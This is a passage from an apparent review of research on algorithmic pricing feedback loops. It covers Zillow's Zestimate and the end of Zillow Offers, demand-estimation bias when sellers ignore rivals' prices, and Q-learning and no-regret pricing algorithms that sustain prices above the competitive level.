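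### When an estimate seems more accurate because people trust it

In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Nikhil Malik and Emaad Manzoor are concerned more with how accurate the algorithm appears to be than with the error in any one price. Zillow judges its estimates by comparing them with sale prices. Suppose a house is worth $500,000 and the estimate is $550,000. If buyers and sellers ignore the estimate, the house sells for about $500,000 and Zillow records an error of $50,000. If they give the estimate a weight of 0.2, the house sells for $510,000 and the recorded error falls to $40,000, even though the estimate is still $50,000 too high.

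In the model, with reliance α as the weight people give to the estimate,

measured error² = (1 − α)² × (true error² + noise in sale prices²).

People choose α by comparing the measured error with the error they would make on their own:

α = own error² / (own error² + measured error²).

More reliance on the algorithm lowers its measured error, and a lower measured error increases reliance. In Malik and Manzoor's example, the algorithm's measured error on million-dollar homes is $20,000 before anyone sees the estimates, and people's own error is $10,000, so reliance starts at 0.2. This reduces the measured error to $16,000, which raises reliance to 0.28. The cycle continues until reliance reaches 0.5 and the measured error falls to $10,000. The true error is still about $18,700.

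This resting point is fragile. Under the equations, reliance returns to 0.5 if it drops slightly, but if it rises to 0.55, it keeps rising until people rely on the estimate completely. From then on every house sells for its estimate, so the measured error is zero and mistakes can no longer be detected from sales data. Full reliance is the only possible outcome if the algorithm's true error starts out less than about twice people's own, so a more accurate algorithm is more likely to lead to full reliance.

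Malik and Manzoor accept that mistakes in individual prices fade as long as people also use other information, and that the mistakes don't add up to a market-wide bubble, because some prices are too high and others too low. But while the simulation by Fu and colleagues kept people's response to the estimate constant, Malik and Manzoor assume that it grows as the measured error falls, so the loop gain can rise to 1.

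The evidence doesn't settle which assumption is closer to the truth. Malik and Manzoor found that reliance does vary with the width of the range that Zillow displays around each estimate, but that it was low on average. In data from the same three cities, a $10,000 higher estimate raised the expected sale price by only $1,500. At that reliance of 0.15, the measured error would be about 15 percent too small, a modest distortion. For reasons nobody has explained, the figures from Fu and colleagues imply a much stronger total effect on sale prices, about 0.7, which would make the measured error about 70 percent too small.

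In their 2022 version, Fu and colleagues found that people relied less on the estimate where estimates for nearby homes had missed the actual prices, which may limit the feedback. But this check weakens as reliance grows, since prices then match the estimates whether or not the estimates are right. It would be more dependable if sellers knew the true error. Malik and Manzoor show that reliance then no longer reinforces itself.

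### Errors that only push upwards

Averaging cancels errors only if high and low estimates affect sale prices equally. Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, argue that the effects are unequal when sellers have more bargaining power than buyers. In their model, a home always sells for the higher of the estimate and the owner's valuation.

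Suppose two neighbouring houses are each worth $400,000, but an algorithm estimates them at $410,000 and $390,000. The estimates are right on average. The first house sells for $410,000, and the second sells for $400,000 because its owner knows the estimate is too low. The algorithm averages the unexpected $10,000 over both houses and treats it as a $5,000 rise in the value of the location. If the owners also accept the new location value, the houses next sell for $415,000 and $405,000, and the algorithm adds another $5,000. Overestimates can also push prices up when neighbours see a house sell for more than it is worth and raise their own asking prices.

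Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million homes and found that prices rose faster when the algorithm's errors were larger, even though its estimates were too low as often as they were too high. However, the model leaves out shortages of money and surpluses of homes, either of which could stop the rise.

The endless growth also depends on owners passing the whole increase in location value on to the next buyer (a gain of 1). With a gain of 0.8, the same push of $5,000 per round would raise prices until they leveled off $25,000 too high.

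Some evidence supports the one-sidedness. In 2022, Fu and colleagues found that both buyers and sellers relied more on an estimate when it was close to or above the value implied by comparable local homes than when it was below. This is much weaker than a rule that homes never sell below the estimate. But neither their simulation nor the Covid test refutes the objection, because the simulation used the same response in both directions and the Covid test could not have detected a push that was equal everywhere.

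### Gains for buyers and sellers

An estimate can influence prices and still be useful. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (2025) modelled the sale of more than 4,000 homes in Pittsburgh between February and October 2019 and found that the Zestimate increased sellers' profits by 4.2 percent on average. It also increased buyers' surplus, the difference between what a home is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays, by 5.4 percent. The Zestimate made sellers less uncertain about their home's value, so they could hold out for a buyer who particularly wanted the home.

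The estimates were less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, but people there gained more from them because they had less other information. Buyers' surplus rose by 8.3 percent in poor neighbourhoods and 6 percent in rich ones, Miller reports for Carnegie Mellon University in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*.

The model leaves out bidding wars. It also assumes that the Zestimate is right on average, so it measures the value of an estimate that the loop has not distorted. Malik and Manzoor find a similar benefit in their model, since people who share an estimate disagree less and negotiate a deal at lower cost. But when people rely fully on the estimate, a seller's outcome depends on whether it happens to be too high or too low, and risk-averse sellers can end up worse off than with no estimate.

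### The end of Zillow Offers

Zillow also bought homes itself through Zillow Offers, a business it began in 2018. It made quick offers to owners, then renovated and resold the homes. On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. In the third quarter it had bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter. The loss included a $304 million write-down on homes that Zillow had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, equal to about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

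Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the end of Zillow's home-buying business on "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found it too hard to predict prices six months or more ahead, and that the business needed too much capital. The timing fits this explanation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Zillow misread a fast-moving pandemic market just as it was expanding. Third-quarter revenue from Zillow Offers was more than six times that of a year earlier.

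A buyer of this kind can also lose money when its valuations are right on average. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000 and the company offers $420,000 for one and $380,000 for the other. Only the first owner accepts, so the company overpays by $20,000 for the one house it buys. Economists call this adverse selection. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, note that companies making instant offers are exposed to it because they rely on sellers for information about the property. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) analysed the problem a year before the closure, and Stanford GSB reports that co-author Amit Seru was not surprised by the closure. Adverse selection can explain why the business had thin or negative margins all along. It doesn't by itself explain a sudden write-down in one quarter, although it does more damage when valuations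 become less accurate.

A feedback loop could have contributed if Zillow's purchases had raised recorded prices, and those prices had then raised its next offers. This was conceivable because companies with Zillow's business model concentrated on cities such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas, where they sometimes bought hundreds of similar houses. Vanek Smith reported worries that these companies could inflate local prices, but the worries don't establish that they did, and Zillow did not mention a loop in its announcement.

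Zillow's losses also count against a fully self-fulfilling loop. Resale prices would have risen with Zillow's valuations in such a loop, but they didn't, and Zillow lost money as a result. Malik and Manzoor expected a company like Zillow to profit from an uncorrected loop, because gains and losses on individual homes would average out over many sales. It remains possible that a weaker loop raised purchase prices for a while and then broke down. To test this, researchers would need to check whether estimates and offers rose faster near homes Zillow had just bought than near similar homes bought by others. Without such a test, poor forecasting is the best-supported explanation, with adverse selection as a likely contributor.

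## Pricing systems that estimate demand without counting rivals' prices

Zillow learned that it had overpaid for homes when it could not resell them at the prices it expected. A shop's pricing software can stay wrong without ever causing such a loss. Much of this software fits a line to the shop's own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right, adds the new sales to the data, and fits the line again. The line leaves out rivals' prices, even though customers compare prices between shops.

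Sellers have practical reasons for the omission. Rivals' prices can be costly to collect, and a seller may not know whose prices matter. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, point out that an Amazon seller also competes with other websites and with local shops. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of the sellers of Amazon's best-selling products ran algorithms that took rivals' prices into account. (The next section deals with systems that do react to rivals.)

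### How the missing price changes the demand line

Suppose a market has two sellers, and seller i's sales are

qᵢ = a − b pᵢ + c pⱼ,

where pᵢ is its own price and pⱼ is the rival's. A seller's own price affects its sales more than the rival's price does, so b is larger than c. But seller i fits a line with only its own price in it. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of sales and price divided by the variance of price. Substituting the true demand for sales gives

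fitted slope = −b + c r, with r = Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Var(pᵢ).

r measures how much the rival's price has tended to move when seller i's own price moved by one unit. If the two prices have moved together, r is positive and the estimated slope is too close to zero, so customers look less price-sensitive than they are. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Random noise in demand adds a second error, which fades only if the seller keeps varying its price enough.

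Wu and Zeevi's *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses a market in which a seller's sales equal 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. Suppose the seller charges 1.50 one day and 1.70 the next while its rival stays at 1.60. Its sales fall from 1.64 to 1.44, which gives the true slope of −1 for sales against its own price. If the rival also moves from 1.50 to 1.70 on the same days, the seller's same price change lowers its sales only from 1.60 to 1.48, because the rival's increase keeps some customers from leaving. The estimated slope is then −0.6.

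The next step is to choose a price. With no costs, the best price for a fitted line is its intercept divided by twice the size of its slope. A fitted line always passes through the average price and average sales, so its intercept here is a + c × (rival's average price) − c r × (own average price). Therefore

next price = (a + c p̄ⱼ − c r p̄ᵢ) / (2(b − c r)),

where the bars mark averages over the seller's history. If both sellers have the same r and have settled on the same price p, both averages and the next price equal p, and the equation reduces to

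p = a / (2b − c − c r).

| r | Fitted slope | Price where both settle | Revenue of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 | 2.60 |

When r = 0, this is the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, and when r = 1 it is the joint-monopoly price, which maximizes the two sellers' combined profit.

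Prediction error is zero in every row. With r = 1, for example, the fitted line is 2.5 − 0.6p, which correctly predicts sales of 1.25 at the price of 2.08. The line is wrong only at prices the seller isn't charging. If one seller alone cut its price to 1.67, its revenue would rise from 2.60 to 2.78, but the line predicts a fall to 2.50. The software therefore never makes the cut that would reveal the error, and the distortion is entrenched.

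For a given r, the loop gain is small. If both sellers' average prices are 0.10 too high, their next prices are 0.02 too high when r is 0 and not too high when r is 1. Prices therefore settle easily, at a level that depends on the history that produced r.

### Which prices can persist

Some writers on revenue management have defended leaving rivals' prices out of demand estimates. They suggest that the fitted line may already reflect competition because the data come from a market with competitors. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined this idea in repeated pricing games between two sellers. Prices converged to the competitive price in some situations and to the joint-monopoly price in others. In still others, prices could settle at many different points, depending on the initial conditions.

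The price sellers reach depends on what they know at the start. If each seller already knows the true slope, −b, and estimates only the intercept, its estimate is a + c pⱼ. This is exactly right for the rival's current price, and repeated best replies lead to the competitive price. Suppose instead that each seller knows the intercept, a, and estimates only the slope. If both charge p, each sells a − (b − c)p and infers a slope of −(b − c). After this single step, each charges a/(2(b − c)), which is the joint-monopoly price.

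Many prices can persist when sellers have to estimate both numbers. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026), Cooper and colleagues showed this by constructing, for each target price, a three-period price history after which prices stay there. For example, suppose one seller's first three prices are 1.89, 1.69 and 1.79, and the other's are 1.89, 1.79 and 1.69. Both sellers' prices average 1.79 and r is 0.5 for each, so each fitted line gives 1.79 as the best price. Without demand noise, sales at that price fall exactly on the line, so the line never changes again.

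In a similar construction by Baek and colleagues, any price from 1.25 to 2.08 can persist in the example market. Sellers whose prices stay above the competitive price earn more than they would with the correct model, a possibility that Cooper and colleagues also noted. But a hand-picked history shows only that a price can last, not how often real sellers would end up charging it.

### Experiments that fall into step

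Hansen, Misra and Pai let the algorithms choose which prices to test. Their sellers use a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB). For each possible price, the algorithm adds a bonus to the average profit earned at that price so far, then charges the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices it has tried less often. Although the algorithm doesn't fit a demand line, it also leaves out rivals' prices, because it treats the profit at each price as depending on that price alone.

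In a simulation, two sellers chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 for two million rounds. The competitive price was 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price 0.80. The median long-run price was higher when profits contained less random noise and so gave each seller better information. It was 0.47 when the noise could be up to ten times the largest possible profit, 0.64 when it could be up to the same size as that profit, and 0.75 when it could be up to a tenth of it. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of runs in the noisiest market and 69 percent in the least noisy one.

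A simple case with two prices and no noise shows how this happens. Suppose the sellers in the earlier example can charge only 1.56 or 2.08. Each earns 2.60 if both charge the high price and 2.44 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 2.77 and the other earns 2.17. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

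In the first two rounds, each algorithm tries each price once. The two end up with identical records, whether they try the prices in the same order or in opposite orders. Because the algorithms are also identical, they choose the same price in round three and every later round, so neither seller sees what happens when only one of them charges the low price. Each effectively compares 2.60 with 2.44, and Hansen and colleagues proved that the share of rounds at the low price falls towards zero.

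Noise in demand gives the sellers different records, and their experiments drift apart. Random experiments have the same effect. When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with an algorithm that picks a random price in 1 percent of rounds and otherwise charges the best price so far, the median settled at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. (The paper describes sellers in the UCB simulations as overestimating price sensitivity, but a slope too close to zero means that they underestimate it.)

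Hansen and colleagues looked for the pattern in real prices by re-analysing records of 830 products on Amazon from 2014 and 2015. Correlations between the prices of the top two sellers clustered near 0 and near 1, much as in the simulations. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which neither seller appeared to use software that reacts to rivals, and 0.14 for pairs in which both did. The top two sellers also charged more, relative to other sellers, for products with steady demand, which the researchers judged by how evenly new reviews arrived. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers could not see the sellers' algorithms, sales or costs, and a wholesale price that both sellers pay could also move their prices together.

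### Experiments on a shared timetable

Lin and Sarıtaç (2025), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, also studied sellers who estimate demand by fitting a line. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç derived a stability condition under which two such sellers converge to the competitive price, and identified two causes of higher prices: correlated exploration and a difference in how quickly the two algorithms respond.

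Light and Wang worked out the effect of correlated exploration in more detail. Their sellers work in batches. During each batch, a seller adds small random changes to a fixed base price. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone, moves its base price part of the way towards the best price implied by the line, and starts the next batch. Because only the random changes move prices within a batch, r depends only on how the sellers' changes are related.

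Light and Wang proved that prices converge as long as each seller's demand depends enough on its own price compared with rivals' prices, and demand isn't too curved. In a common model of consumer choice, the second requirement typically means that no seller's market share is too large. Prices settle where each seller acts as if a one-unit change in its price would lead its rival to change price by r. Economists have studied such beliefs since the 1920s under the name "conjectural variations", and critics have objected that sellers have no reason to hold them. Here sellers don't need to hold them, because r is a by-product of the regression.

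Sellers can run correlated experiments without talking to each other. Amazon limits how often software may query and change prices, so many programs work in periodic batches. Repricing tools often reset prices at night, and holiday sales change many prices at once. Suppose two sellers use the same repricing service and each charges a higher test price half the time. In half of all periods, the service's schedule makes each seller 80 percent likely to charge it, and in the other half 20 percent likely. When one seller is at its test price, the other is there 68 percent of the time, and otherwise 32 percent. The difference, 0.36, is r, and in the example market it raises the price from 1.56 to 1.72. (A shared timetable is enough for this. A later section covers firms that use the same pricing model.)

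If the experiments are independent, or if every seller includes every rival's price in its regression, prices converge to the competitive level. Including only some rivals can push them below it. Suppose two small shops both watch a large retailer but not each other. The correlation between each shop's experiments and the retailer's is 0.7, and the correlation between the two shops' experiments is 0.3. If the retailer were the only link between the shops, their expected correlation would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because the actual correlation is lower, the shops seem to move in opposite directions once the regression accounts for the retailer's price, and r becomes about −0.37. Each shop then overestimates how price-sensitive its customers are and charges too little.

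### A joint climb after independent experiments

In the markets that Light and Wang studied, prices rose above the competitive level only if the sellers' experiments were correlated. Lin and Sarıtaç found that a difference in how fast the algorithms respond could also raise prices. Baek, Farias and Wu found that prices can rise even when every experiment is independent and all the algorithms respond equally fast, provided that the sellers stop experimenting and keep all their data.

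Suppose the two sellers in the example each spend ten periods charging random prices around 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For simplicity, assume the two sets of prices are exactly uncorrelated and demand has no noise. Each fitted line then has the correct slope, and each seller moves to 1.51, the best reply to the other's average price. But both records now contain a rise of 0.21 in the same period, and this joint move outweighs all ten experiments combined. It raises r from 0 to 0.62, and the next price is 1.79. Prices then rise to 2.00, 2.05 and eventually about 2.08.

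The sellers started 0.26 below the competitive price and ended 0.52 above it, so the error changed sign and doubled in size. The error stops growing by itself because r can't exceed 1 when the sellers' prices move by equal amounts.

Baek and colleagues proved that any number of identical sellers end with prices above the competitive level if they all start below their best reply to the others' average price, or all start above it. When they all start below it, each seller begins by raising its price above its own past average. No seller can be the first to fall back below that average, because its rivals' rising prices keep increasing its sales and therefore its estimate of demand. The prices therefore keep moving together, and r stays positive.

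If all sellers experiment around the same price, with little random variation, the long-run price depends only on the starting price. If they start between the competitive price and the joint-monopoly price, they stay where they started. If they start outside that range, they end at the joint-monopoly price. Larger experiments pull prices back towards the competitive level because they add independent variation to the data.

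If two sellers pick their average test prices at random from a range around the competitive price, the probability that they meet the condition in the proof is at least a quarter for any demand of this form, and 40 percent with b = 1 and c = 0.4. Prices can also end up high when the condition doesn't hold. In a calculation with ten sellers and many ranges of test prices, the average final price exceeded the competitive price in 79 percent of the ranges. The outcome also depends on chance. When two sellers with noisy demand both experimented just below the competitive price, about a quarter of 2,500 runs stayed near it, and the others ended near the joint-monopoly price.

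To see whether this would happen in a more realistic market, Baek and colleagues simulated rented homes in central Boston, using census data and a published model of how renters choose. The simulation had 920 representative households and 801 representative apartments, each priced by its own independent software. They treated the actual rents as competitive and set each landlord's costs to be consistent with that. For most apartments, the joint-monopoly rent was then roughly a quarter higher than the actual rent.

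After 50 periods of random rents and 450 periods of estimating demand and repricing, the median rent was above the competitive level for most of the starting points tested. It was closest to that level when landlords had experimented with rents around it. In further runs, rents were already above the competitive level after five periods of repricing, and most of the increase came within 50. The simulation shows that the mechanism doesn't need identical sellers or straight-line demand. It can't show that Boston's actual rents are too high, because the researchers assumed those rents were competitive.

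### Experiments that never stop

Wu and Zeevi call a seller "oblivious" if it leaves rivals' prices out of its regression and "informed" if it includes them. They first studied two oblivious sellers whose random price changes shrink over time, following the standard advice for a monopolist. Average prices settled, but at a level that depended on chance. In three 10,000-period runs with the same settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the joint-monopoly price, and one near neither.

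The outcome also depended on whether the two sellers experimented equally. Most runs ended above the competitive price when their experiments shrank at the same rate, but prices clustered around the competitive level when one seller's shrank much more slowly. This is because the formula for r divides by the variance of the seller's own price. A seller that varies its price much more than its rival does has an r close to zero, so it learns the true slope and charges the best reply. The rival generally keeps misjudging demand and loses revenue in every period.

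Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller would therefore want to experiment more than the other, until both experiment at a constant rate. They prove that prices then converge to the competitive level if exploration is strong enough compared with the feedback between sellers. This condition seems stricter than necessary, because in their simulations prices also approached the competitive level in all 18 markets that violated it by a factor of 10 to 100. The random-price algorithm tested by Hansen and colleagues, which also never stopped experimenting, gave nearly the same result.

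Constant experiments cost a seller money, because it is usually charging slightly more or less than its best price. The average loss per period is b times the variance of the price changes. In the example, random changes of up to 0.10 in either direction lose about 0.0033 per period, or 0.14 percent of revenue.

Informed sellers avoid this lasting cost. Their regression estimates the effects of their own price and their rivals' prices separately, so they can shrink their price experiments over time and still learn the true demand. Wu and Zeevi found that in a market with both kinds of seller, informed sellers earn the full competitive revenue and oblivious sellers earn less. The difference is tiny, however, when the experiments are as small as those in the example.

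### Why the length of exploration matters

Baek and colleagues and Wu and Zeevi both study sellers who ignore their rivals and experiment independently, yet one paper finds joint-monopoly prices where the other finds competitive ones. The main difference is how long the experiments last. When two sellers move alike, r is roughly

S / (S + n v),

where S is the total squared movement that the sellers' prices have shared, v is the variance of their independent experiments, and n is the number of periods in which they experiment.

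During the climb from 1.30 to 2.08, S reaches about 6. The ten early experiments contribute only 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, so r is above 0.99. If the sellers had kept experimenting at the same rate, n would have kept growing and r would eventually have fallen towards zero. But r falls to one half only when n v equals S, which takes about 2,400 periods if S stays near 6. That is about 25 days for software that reprices every 15 minutes, but more than six years for a shop that reprices daily. Eventual convergence to the competitive price may therefore be of little help to that shop's customers.

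Larger experiments shorten the wait considerably, because doubling their size quadruples v. Discarding old data can also help, because the remaining data no longer include the joint climb, as in the batches Light and Wang describe. But a seller that discards old data and has stopped experimenting has almost no price variation left to estimate demand from.

The other difference is that every seller in the market studied by Baek and colleagues is oblivious to rivals' prices, whereas Wu and Zeevi also allow informed sellers, who observe them. An informed seller does not need a large n to outweigh S, because its regression accounts directly for the rival's part in the joint movement. It does need some periods in which the prices moved separately, since no regression can separate the effects on sales of two prices that have always moved in exact step.

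The loop corrects a pricing error if sellers keep changing their prices independently and these changes come to outweigh their joint price movements. It also corrects the error if sellers include every relevant rival's price in their demand estimates and those prices have sometimes moved separately. It entrenches the error if sellers leave out rivals' prices, their prices have moved together in the past, and their price experiments stop or fade too quickly. Experiments that never stop also entrench the error if they are correlated across sellers.

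### Whether sellers gain by correcting the error

A seller could discover the error by changing its price at random, independently of the other sellers. If one seller in the example cut its price by 0.10 from the joint-monopoly level, its sales would rise by 0.10, whereas the fitted line predicts a rise of only 0.06. But sellers earn more at the joint-monopoly price than at the competitive one, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

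Whether a single firm would gain by using the correct model depends on the market. Suppose the experiments of the two sellers in the example have a correlation r of 0.9, so that both charge 2.02 and earn 2.60. If one seller includes the other's price in its regression, its own price settles at 1.63 and its rival's at 1.92. Its revenue rises to 2.67, while its rival's falls to 2.37. The rival can then raise its revenue by doing the same, after which both earn 2.44. This supports Wu and Zeevi's conclusion that the high prices are fragile, although their result assumes independent experiments.

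Light and Wang found, however, that observing a rival can also reduce a seller's revenue, even in a simple two-seller market, when the products are close substitutes. With a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.9 and r = 0.4, each seller earns 1.17 while both are oblivious. If one seller switches to the correct model, it lowers its price, its rival's price drops too, and its own revenue falls to 1.06. In such a market, a firm that tried the correct model and compared its revenue before and after would probably go back to the old one.

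## Pricing systems that react to each other's moves

Software that tracks rivals' prices avoids the biased demand estimates described in the previous section, but it can also make a seller's next price depend on what a rival has just charged. If a rival matches every price cut the next day, undercutting is no longer profitable, and both sellers may earn the most by keeping prices high. The two booksellers on Amazon each set their price as a fixed multiple of the other's. Most of the systems below develop their own responses, either from experience or from a short written instruction.

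A seller's high price is a mistake if the seller could earn more by pricing differently while its rival's software stayed the same. Better software would probably remove such a mistake, though it can still be profitable when all the sellers make it. If the seller couldn't earn more that way, the high price suits the seller and harms only buyers.

### How a Q-learning seller works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. Pricing researchers have mostly studied a simple form called Q-learning, in which the seller keeps a table. Each row is a situation, usually the prices that all sellers charged in the last period, and each column is a price the seller could charge now. The cell holds a running estimate, Q, of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the seller updates one cell:

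new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [ π + δ · max Q(s′, p′) ]

- s is the situation the seller was in, and p is the price it charged.
- π is the profit it earned in that period.
- s′ is the situation that followed, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest estimate in that row, or what the seller now expects from carrying on.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned one period later.
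- α is the learning rate, the weight of the new result against the old estimate.

The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row. Sometimes it explores by picking a price at random, which it does less often over time.

Suppose two sellers can charge only 1.473, the competitive price, or 1.925, the joint-monopoly price. Each earns 0.3375 per period if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180. Let the learning rate α be 0.15 and the discount factor δ be 0.95, and suppose both sellers have just charged the high price and one of them estimates the value of doing so again at 6. If the rival also repeats the high price, the estimate rises only to 6.006. If the rival happens to test the low price, the seller earns 0.1180 and ends up in a situation it values at,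 say, 4.5, so the estimate drops to 5.76.

Q-learning with enough exploration provably finds the best policy in an unchanging environment. That guarantee no longer holds when a rival seller is also learning, because each seller's prices help to change the rival behaviour whose effects it is estimating.

### High prices that survive a forced cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two such sellers with the same competitive and joint-monopoly prices. Each seller chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the joint-monopoly one, and remembered only the last period, so its table had 3,375 cells. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. A session ended once neither seller's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods,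 which took 850,000 periods on average for settings in the middle of the range.

Average profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level, depending on the settings. In the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

To learn why neither seller undercut the other, researchers waited until learning had finished, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and then let both programs carry on. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices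 were just drifting back to a resting point. The disturbance dies out, so the loop gain is below 1, but prices return to a distorted level.

Two further checks support the idea that the sellers had learned to punish. Punishment is a weaker deterrent when a seller gives future profits little weight, and at a discount factor of 0.35 the profit gain fell to 16 percent, of which rounding to the permitted prices could account for as much as 12 points. Sellers with no memory, which can't punish anyone, also gained little. The high prices were hardly a mistake by the test above, since in about half of the sessions each seller's pricing was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average sellers lost only 0.2 percent of their profit by replying imperfectly.

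### Learned punishment or missed opportunities

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, disputed this reading. They studied the version with two prices, which is small enough to list every strategy and find all the pairs in which each seller's strategy is the best reply to the other's. There turned out to be three:

- Both always charge the low price.
- Both charge the high price until someone cuts, and the low price ever after ("grim trigger").
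- Both charge the high price if their last prices were equal, and the low price if they differed ("win-stay, lose-shift").

Of 1,000 simulated pairs, about 41 percent ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2 percent in grim trigger and 4 percent in always charging the low price. In the remaining 53 percent, at least one seller's strategy was not the best reply to the other's. Both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so strategies that punish price cuts and are best replies to each other can't explain all the high prices. This best-reply test is stricter than Calvano and colleagues' because it also covers situations that no longer arise once prices have settled.

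Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being in equilibrium. Both sellers always charge the high price, except right after a period in which only seller A charged the low one, when both charge the low price once. If A is forced to cut, it loses money and prices recover, just as in the simulations. But this test on A can't reveal that B is making a mistake by charging the high price. If B charged the low price every day, A would keep charging the high one, and B would earn 9 percent more.

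Such lopsided pairs were probably rare in the 15-price simulations. If they had been common, forced price cuts would often have been profitable, since the researchers would have forced the cut on the unpunished seller about half the time. Den Boer and colleagues argue only that the price pattern doesn't rule out the possibility that most of those outcomes were mistakes.

Their objection about time is harder to answer. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 percent of the total it is designed to maximise, and learning took at least 400,000 periods. During those first 165 periods, the sellers price almost entirely at random. They earn more than competitive profits only because most of the permitted prices are above the competitive one. If the permitted prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, the sellers would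 earn about 22 percent less than by competing. Making the sellers more patient does not help, because in the two-price version the punishing strategies disappear as the discount factor approaches 1.

A firm could also choose different software. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a standard no-regret method that gradually favours the prices that have earned most. They used a discount factor of 0.9999 and included profits earned during learning. Two Q-learning sellers each gained 49 percent of the difference between competitive and joint-monopoly profit. When only one firm switched to Exp3, it gained 62 percent and its rival gained 26 percent. When both used Exp3, each gained 37 percent. Staying with Q-learning is therefore a mistake for either firm, because switching earns it more whichever of the two methods its rival uses, but both firms earn less if both switch than if neither does.

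Later simulations show that pricing algorithms can learn to punish price cuts, but that high prices alone don't prove they have. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, present evidence that seemingly collusive prices can result from too little exploration during learning, and that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. The original team reported in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023) that learners sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) used a simpler market, where the strategies can be read directly, and found that the most successful algorithms had learned win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that punishes price cuts.

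Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that both explanations applied in simulated financial markets. Their Q-learning traders had private information about an asset. As a group they earned more if each traded on it cautiously, because large orders moved the price and revealed the information. When there was little random trading by others, the traders learned to hold back and to punish those who didn't. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because of a bias in learning. A trader whose large order did badly by chance lowered its estimate of how profitable large orders were, seldom tried one again, and so never corrected the estimate. All the traders learned by the same method and shared the bias, which raised their profits at other investors' expense.

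### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proved that sellers who optimise can keep prices high without threatening to punish price cuts, although economists have often held that such threats are necessary. In the paper's model, one seller first adopts a no-regret learning algorithm, which ensures that in the long run no single fixed price would have earned it noticeably more. The other seller then chooses fixed probabilities for its possible prices and draws a price from them every day, whatever the learner does, so it can't threaten to punish a price cut.

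Suppose a learning algorithm and a second seller compete for a customer who will pay up to $1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Neither seller has any costs, so ordinary competition would push the price down to almost nothing. But suppose the second seller sets its price at random, so that the price is at least p with probability 0.37/p, for any p between $0.37 and $1. The learner then makes the sale 74 percent of the time if it charges just under $0.50, and 37 percent of the time if it charges just under $1. Either way it earns about $0.37 on average. A slight adjustment to the odds makes the highest price the most profitable, and the learner settles there. The second seller is then cheaper 63 percent of the time and also earns about $0.37 on average, so together they collect 74 percent of what a monopolist would.

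No other price would earn the learner more against those odds, so it isn't making a mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the second seller needn't be making one either. Suppose the learner meets a stronger condition: it couldn't have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Then the second seller can use fixed odds for which neither firm would gain by switching to any other algorithm, even though the resulting price harms customers.

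The result depends on one seller committing to a fixed policy. When both sellers in the simple market used common "mean-based" no-regret learners, prices converged to the competitive level.

### Reaction speed and the German petrol stations

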